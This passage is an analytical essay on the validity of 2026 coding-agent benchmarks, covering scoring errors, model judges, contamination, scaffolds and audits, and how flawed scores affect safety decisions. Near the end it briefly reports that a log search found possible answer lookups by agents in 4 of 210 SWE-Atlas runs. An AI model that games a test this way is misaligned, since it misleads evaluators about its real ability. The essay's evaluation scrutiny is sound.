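OpenAI also uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and says that flawed results can misrepresent the safety case for a model. The company may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards if a score is too low, or may delay a useful model or restrict its users unnecessarily if the score is too high.

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect a decision. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. If safeguards would prevent the harm, a company should add them when:

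p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should act once the probability exceeds 10%. For a buyer deciding whether to let an agent merge code without review, wrongly trusting the agent may be nine times as bad as reviewing its code unnecessarily. In that case, the buyer should be at least 90% sure that the agent is reliable before dropping review. The same score could therefore justify both safeguards at the laboratory and continued supervision by the buyer.

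Strict tests are particularly worrying in safety evaluations because they can make an agent look less capable than it is. At the error rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-bench Pro, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, which would put it below the threshold of a rule that required safeguards at 65%. Contamination usually makes an agent look more capable on new problems than it is, which could also be unsafe if a laboratory relied on the agent to write security software or check other models' work.

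The right criterion also depends on the decision. METR's merge rate suits a company that wants code its engineers can maintain. It would be a poor measure of how well a model could write malicious software, because an attacker needs a program that works, can keep asking for revisions until it does, and doesn't need a maintainer to approve the style.

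## How newer benchmarks try to remove irrelevant variance

Several benchmarks released in 2026 use different ways of writing tasks, grading solutions or protecting answers. Most of these changes remove one source of irrelevant variance but add another. The benchmarks' publishers all have a commercial interest in the results. Datacurve, Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell data to AI developers, Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, and Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot.

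### Tasks and tests written from scratch

Datacurve's DeepSWE is designed to keep memorised fixes and overly strict tests from distorting scores. In *DeepSWE*, a talk given on behalf of the company, Shi (2026) asks whether an agent can make a substantial change to a repository when nobody has published a solution. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source repositories and never submitted the solutions to those projects. The hidden tests check what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. Agents have no internet access, and all current entries use the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

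The requests are short for the work they require. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* reports medians of 273 words for the instructions, 612 added lines for the reference solutions and 38 hidden tests per task.

On 10 September 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gave scores on version 1.1 of 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.0% for Cognition's own model SWE-2 and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 113 tasks, the margin of error for generalising to similar tasks could be as large as:

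1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 113) = 0.08, or 8 points

DeepSWE narrows this somewhat by averaging four runs of each task, and comparing agents on the same tasks is more precise. But Astra's lead over SWE-2 is still about one task.

Running every model in the same scaffold removes differences between scaffolds, but a model that happens to suit that scaffold still has an advantage. DeepSWE counts a run that exceeds the context window as a failure, so a model with a small window could fail a task that it would finish in a scaffold that condenses the history.

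The protection against memorisation may not last either. The public download of Datacurve's *DeepSWE* includes the hidden tests and reference solutions, so they could end up in training data. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. This gives developers more reason to train for DeepSWE.

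### Maintainers' criteria for a mergeable patch

Cognition's FrontierCode targets patches that pass the tests but that no maintainer would merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote them and spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them merging a patch, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise:

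score = (weight of the criteria it meets) ÷ (weight of all criteria)

Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or require the agent's own tests to fail on the unrepaired code. A language model judges qualities such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to make a deliberately bad solution pass the criteria and writes a good alternative solution to check whether it fails them.

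Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement on SWE-bench Pro, but describe it once as a lower false positive rate and once as fewer false positives and false negatives. They don't explain who decided which solutions were really correct, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Maintainers' criteria can also turn a personal preference into a requirement. In one task, the agent must send all of a C++ program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is the same, but a blocker requires the function for the whole message, so the patch scores zero.

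Lu and colleagues have a sensible reason for the rule, because a later change to where `LOG_WARNING()` writes would split those messages in two. But another maintainer might merge the patch and tidy it later. Maintainers do disagree, and METR found that some rejected patches their own projects had merged. Cognition could measure this disagreement by having two maintainers of the same project independently sort the criteria into blockers and non-blockers.

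On 27 October 2026 the company released a harder version with more repositories, larger changes and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the two versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
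| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, so the company at least didn't design the new version to favor it. SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. The gain from Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks, which suggests that SWE-2 didn't fall in rank because it was trained too narrowly on tasks like those in version 1.1. Both models' scores dropped much more than the leaders' scores did.

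Version 2.0 adds "thoroughness" criteria. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. SWE-bench's audits counted some unstated requirements as defects, but Cognition says an agent can infer the thoroughness requirements from the request and the codebase. The best way to check this would be to test, for each criterion, whether engineers who have not seen the criteria infer the same requirement.

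Cognition's reporting method adds some variance. Models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition also runs each model at every available level of reasoning effort and reports the best result, which favours models with more levels. Suppose a model is equally good at four levels and its average score at each level has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the four scores will be about 1 point too high on average, while the score of a model with only one level won't be inflated this way. Choosing the level on one set of runs and reporting the score from another would remove this bias.

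### Rubrics for questions, tests and refactoring

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) covers kinds of work that most coding benchmarks leave out. Experts write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a language model grades the agent's work against it. An answer to a question about a codebase must meet every criterion. Many of these questions require the agent to run the program and report what it observed, not just read the code.

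To grade test-writing tasks, the evaluators run the agent's tests on the working code, then run them again after replacing the code under test with a stub that does nothing. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second. In one task, the stub made an email-processing function always return 0. GPT-5.4's test used messages the function should ignore, for which 0 is the right answer, so the test passed on the stub too.

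Refactoring shows most clearly why tests alone are not enough. An agent can leave the old code next to the new code without changing what the program does. If only the tests counted, every model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. Pass rates on the required rubric criteria, such as removing obsolete code, were about 15 to 40 points lower.

In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.4 in Codex led with 43.5% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with 41.9%. Each passed only 29.2% of the tasks in all three runs.

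### Tests that adapt to the solution

Requests in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* don't have to list function names and can be much shorter, because an AI validation agent follows experts' instructions to write new behavioural tests for each submission. Snorkel contrasts a SWE-bench Pro request of 6,008 characters, which mentions about 39 names from the code, with a realistic one of 639 characters that mentions none.

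The headline score counts "tasteful solves", which pass the tests and also meet quality thresholds, such as less than twice a set measure of bloat and more than 2 out of 5 for following the codebase's practices. On the June 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.8 leads with 24.0%, and GPT-5.5 has 16.0%. A working solution just over the bloat limit counts the same as one that crashes, so small errors in measuring bloat could change the result.

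FrontierCode uses a similar method for its more complex tasks. A language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application's code, to match the names the agent chose. Lu and colleagues then run the edited tests as usual.

The new risk is that agents no longer take the same test. A validation agent might write more thorough tests for code in a familiar style, and a model that edits the application might accidentally fix a bug in it. In item response terms, a task's difficulty would then depend on which agent attempts it. To check for this, evaluators could have the validation agent write tests for the same patch several times and count how often the verdict changes. They could also rename every identifier in a faulty patch and see whether the new tests still catch the fault.

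### How far to trust a model as judge

SWE-Atlas has the most detailed published evidence on its judge. People and three models each graded the same 200 rubric items on answers by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Raghavendra and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Opus 4.5 agreed most with people (0.88), ahead of GPT-5 (0.84) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.78), so it became the judge. If people and the judge each marked half the criteria as met, 0.88 would correspond to 94% agreement.

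That sounds high, but a small error rate per criterion becomes large when an answer must meet all of them. Codebase questions have about ten criteria each. If the judge wrongly fails 6% of the criteria that a perfect answer meets, and these errors are independent, the answer will pass only about half the time:

0.94¹⁰ = 0.54

The real loss is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster on a few ambiguous criteria and people made some of the mistakes behind the 6%. But even a slight bias toward one style could distort a ranking. If the judge's error rate is 3% for answers in its favored style and 6% for other answers, a perfect answer would pass 74% of the time in the favored style (0.97¹⁰) and 54% of the time in another (0.94¹⁰).

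Averaging repeated runs of the judge would not help much, because most of its mistakes recur. When Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of the criteria. Opus 4.5 also wrote some of the answers in the comparison with people, so reporting agreement separately for its own answers and GPT-5's would show whether it is biased towards its own work.

Agreement between model judges is lower than the best agreement between a judge and people. On 1,306 judgements, kappa was 0.74 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 0.84 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues advise comparing only scores from the same version of the same judge. Berndt and colleagues add that even a consistent rubric score needs separate evidence that it reflects code quality.

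### Generated tasks

Writing tasks by hand is slow, and old tasks are awkward to run because they need old versions of other software. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method from Microsoft Research, instead creates tasks by undoing old fixes in a project's current code. It first tries to reverse the original patch. If the code has changed too much, it looks for the matching block in the current version. If that fails too, an AI agent recreates the fault, as it did for 68% of the finished tasks. The target tests must pass on the current code, fail once the fault is back and pass again after the repair.

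Qi and colleagues built 900 tasks from 1,130 changes and ran four agents on both the original and the reconstructed versions. The agents solved 41.1% of each set, and the outcome was the same for 89.7% of the pairs. The 10.3% that differed is roughly what chance would produce, since rerunning an agent changed the outcome of 13% of hard tasks in Liu and Han's experiment.

Claude Opus 4.8 recreated the faults, which might have favoured other Claude models, but there is little sign of this. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 more of the 900 reconstructed tasks than of the originals, but GPT-5.6 Terra also solved 10 more. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 18 fewer of the reconstructed tasks.

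The method does not solve the problem of memorised fixes. The agent has to restore something that the project's public code already contains, and models may have trained on that code. Equal pass rates on the two versions don't show whether memory helped equally on both or not at all.

Qi and colleagues also built 1,000 tasks from 11 private repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11.0% of them in a typical run and 14.6% at least once in three runs. Unfamiliar code may explain some of that low score, but 727 of the requests were just the title of a pull request, and a title often leaves out details the tests require. To determine how much of the difficulty is relevant to software engineering ability, engineers would need to attempt a sample of the tasks with the same information.

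### Private and refreshed task sets

Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Berndt and colleagues left FrontierCode out of their analysis of task data because Cognition has not released the tasks. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro only because 731 of its tasks are public, and nobody outside Scale AI can tell whether the held-out tasks have as many defects. Private tasks are also not completely private, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send them to the model developer's servers.

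A publisher could give an independent auditor confidential access and let the auditor publish the error rates. It could also release old tasks when a new version replaces them, so that outsiders could check past scores while the current test stays private.

Regularly adding new tasks is another defence. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems, so an evaluator can limit a test to those published after the model was trained. But a new batch may be easier or harder than the last. Suppose agent A scores 60% on the January tasks and agent B scores 55% on the June tasks. If an unchanged third agent scored 50% in January and 42% in June, the June tasks were probably about 8 points harder, and B may be the better agent. Exam boards adjust for difficulty in a similar way, by reusing some questions. A coding benchmark can rerun an old agent instead, if that agent did not see the January fixes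 in training.

### Checklists and audit trails

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, covers what benchmark developers should report and sets two validity requirements. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the skill being tested, and outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent completed the task. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, violated outcome validity because it counted some empty responses as successes. The checklist can catch known kinds of defect before release, but someone still has to think of less obvious rival explanations for a high score.

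Ganhotra argued in November 2026 for a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The rule would require each score to come with the results of manual review, any hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, the remaining uncertainty and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra would also apply it to companies' internal benchmarks, such as the "Expert-SWE" test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro falls short too, because OpenAI published its findings without identifying the broken tasks.

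The way auditors choose which tasks to examine can inflate an agent's score on the tasks that remain after an audit. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and auditors who examine only tasks that agents often fail find 82 broken ones, of which this agent had passed 12. Without the broken tasks, its score rises from 80% to 388 ÷ 418 = 93%. Some of that rise comes from the auditors' choice of tasks, because they never checked the easier ones for tests that accept bad patches. An audit trail should therefore also state how the auditors chose which tasks to examine.

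Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page releases 36,289 individual results from 68 systems. A Rasch model fitted to 80% of these results was tested on the rest, where it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84.5% of the time. Outsiders can use the data to look for tasks with unexpected results or groups of tasks that only certain models pass.

### A validity argument for SWE-Atlas refactoring scores

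SWE-Atlas documents its refactoring part in enough detail to work through a full argument. The claim is that higher-scoring agents are better at refactoring code in actively maintained open-source projects when given a single written request.

The first inference is that a solution that passes is a good refactoring. Each task has 18 tests on average, and three experts checked the rubrics and removed criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is good evidence against obvious defects. The rubrics may still favour their authors' designs, although 64% of the tasks specify the interface, so the agent doesn't have to guess it in those cases. The evidence does not include a pass rate for engineers who refactored the same code without seeing the rubrics, which would test for this bias.

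The judge's preferences could also explain the scores. The agreement figures are encouraging, but they combine all three kinds of task, and refactoring criteria may be harder to judge than facts about a codebase. The judge is also an Anthropic model that grades patches from competitors' models. Regrading the existing patches with another company's model would be an inexpensive way to check whether the ranking changes.

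Agents could also score well by remembering the reference solutions, which come from merged code. Raghavendra and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of added lines that an agent's patch shares with the reference by the number of distinct added lines across both. For successful refactorings, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, too low for copying to explain most passes. Opus 4.6 also passed less often than GPT-5.4 (36% against 44%) despite its higher overlap, whereas the reverse would be expected if memory determined the ranking. But a model can remember a design and implement it with different code, so disguising the repositories, as Chen and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified, would be a stronger test.

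Agents could use the internet during the runs, so some might have looked up the answer. The evaluators had removed the project history, and a search of the logs found possible lookups in only 4 of 210 runs, all of which failed. Lookups are therefore unlikely to explain the results, and blocking internet access would remove most of the remaining doubt.

The scaffold matters much more. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% in Claude Code and 38.6% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.4 scored 44.3% in Codex and 38.5% in mini-SWE-agent. Opus's lead is 4.3 points with each company's own scaffold and 0.1 points with the shared one. These results support a claim only about complete agents, because they don't show that either model is better at refactoring.

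Even the 4.3-point gap between the complete agents is about three of the 70 tasks, and the margin of error for one agent's score could be as large as 12 points. The published margin of 3.3 points for the overall SWE-Atlas score is too narrow to generalise to new tasks, because it treats three runs of the same task as three separate tasks. Counting each of the 284 tasks once gives a margin of up to 5.8 points.

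The last step, from these tasks to real projects, has the least support. The tasks come from real repositories and experts wrote the requests, but SWE-Atlas has no evidence that maintainers prefer the refactorings that pass. To test this, maintainers could review a sample of passing and failing patches without knowing which was which, as they did for METR. The benchmark also gives the agent one message and no feedback, so it doesn't measure how well agents refactor when a reviewer asks for changes.
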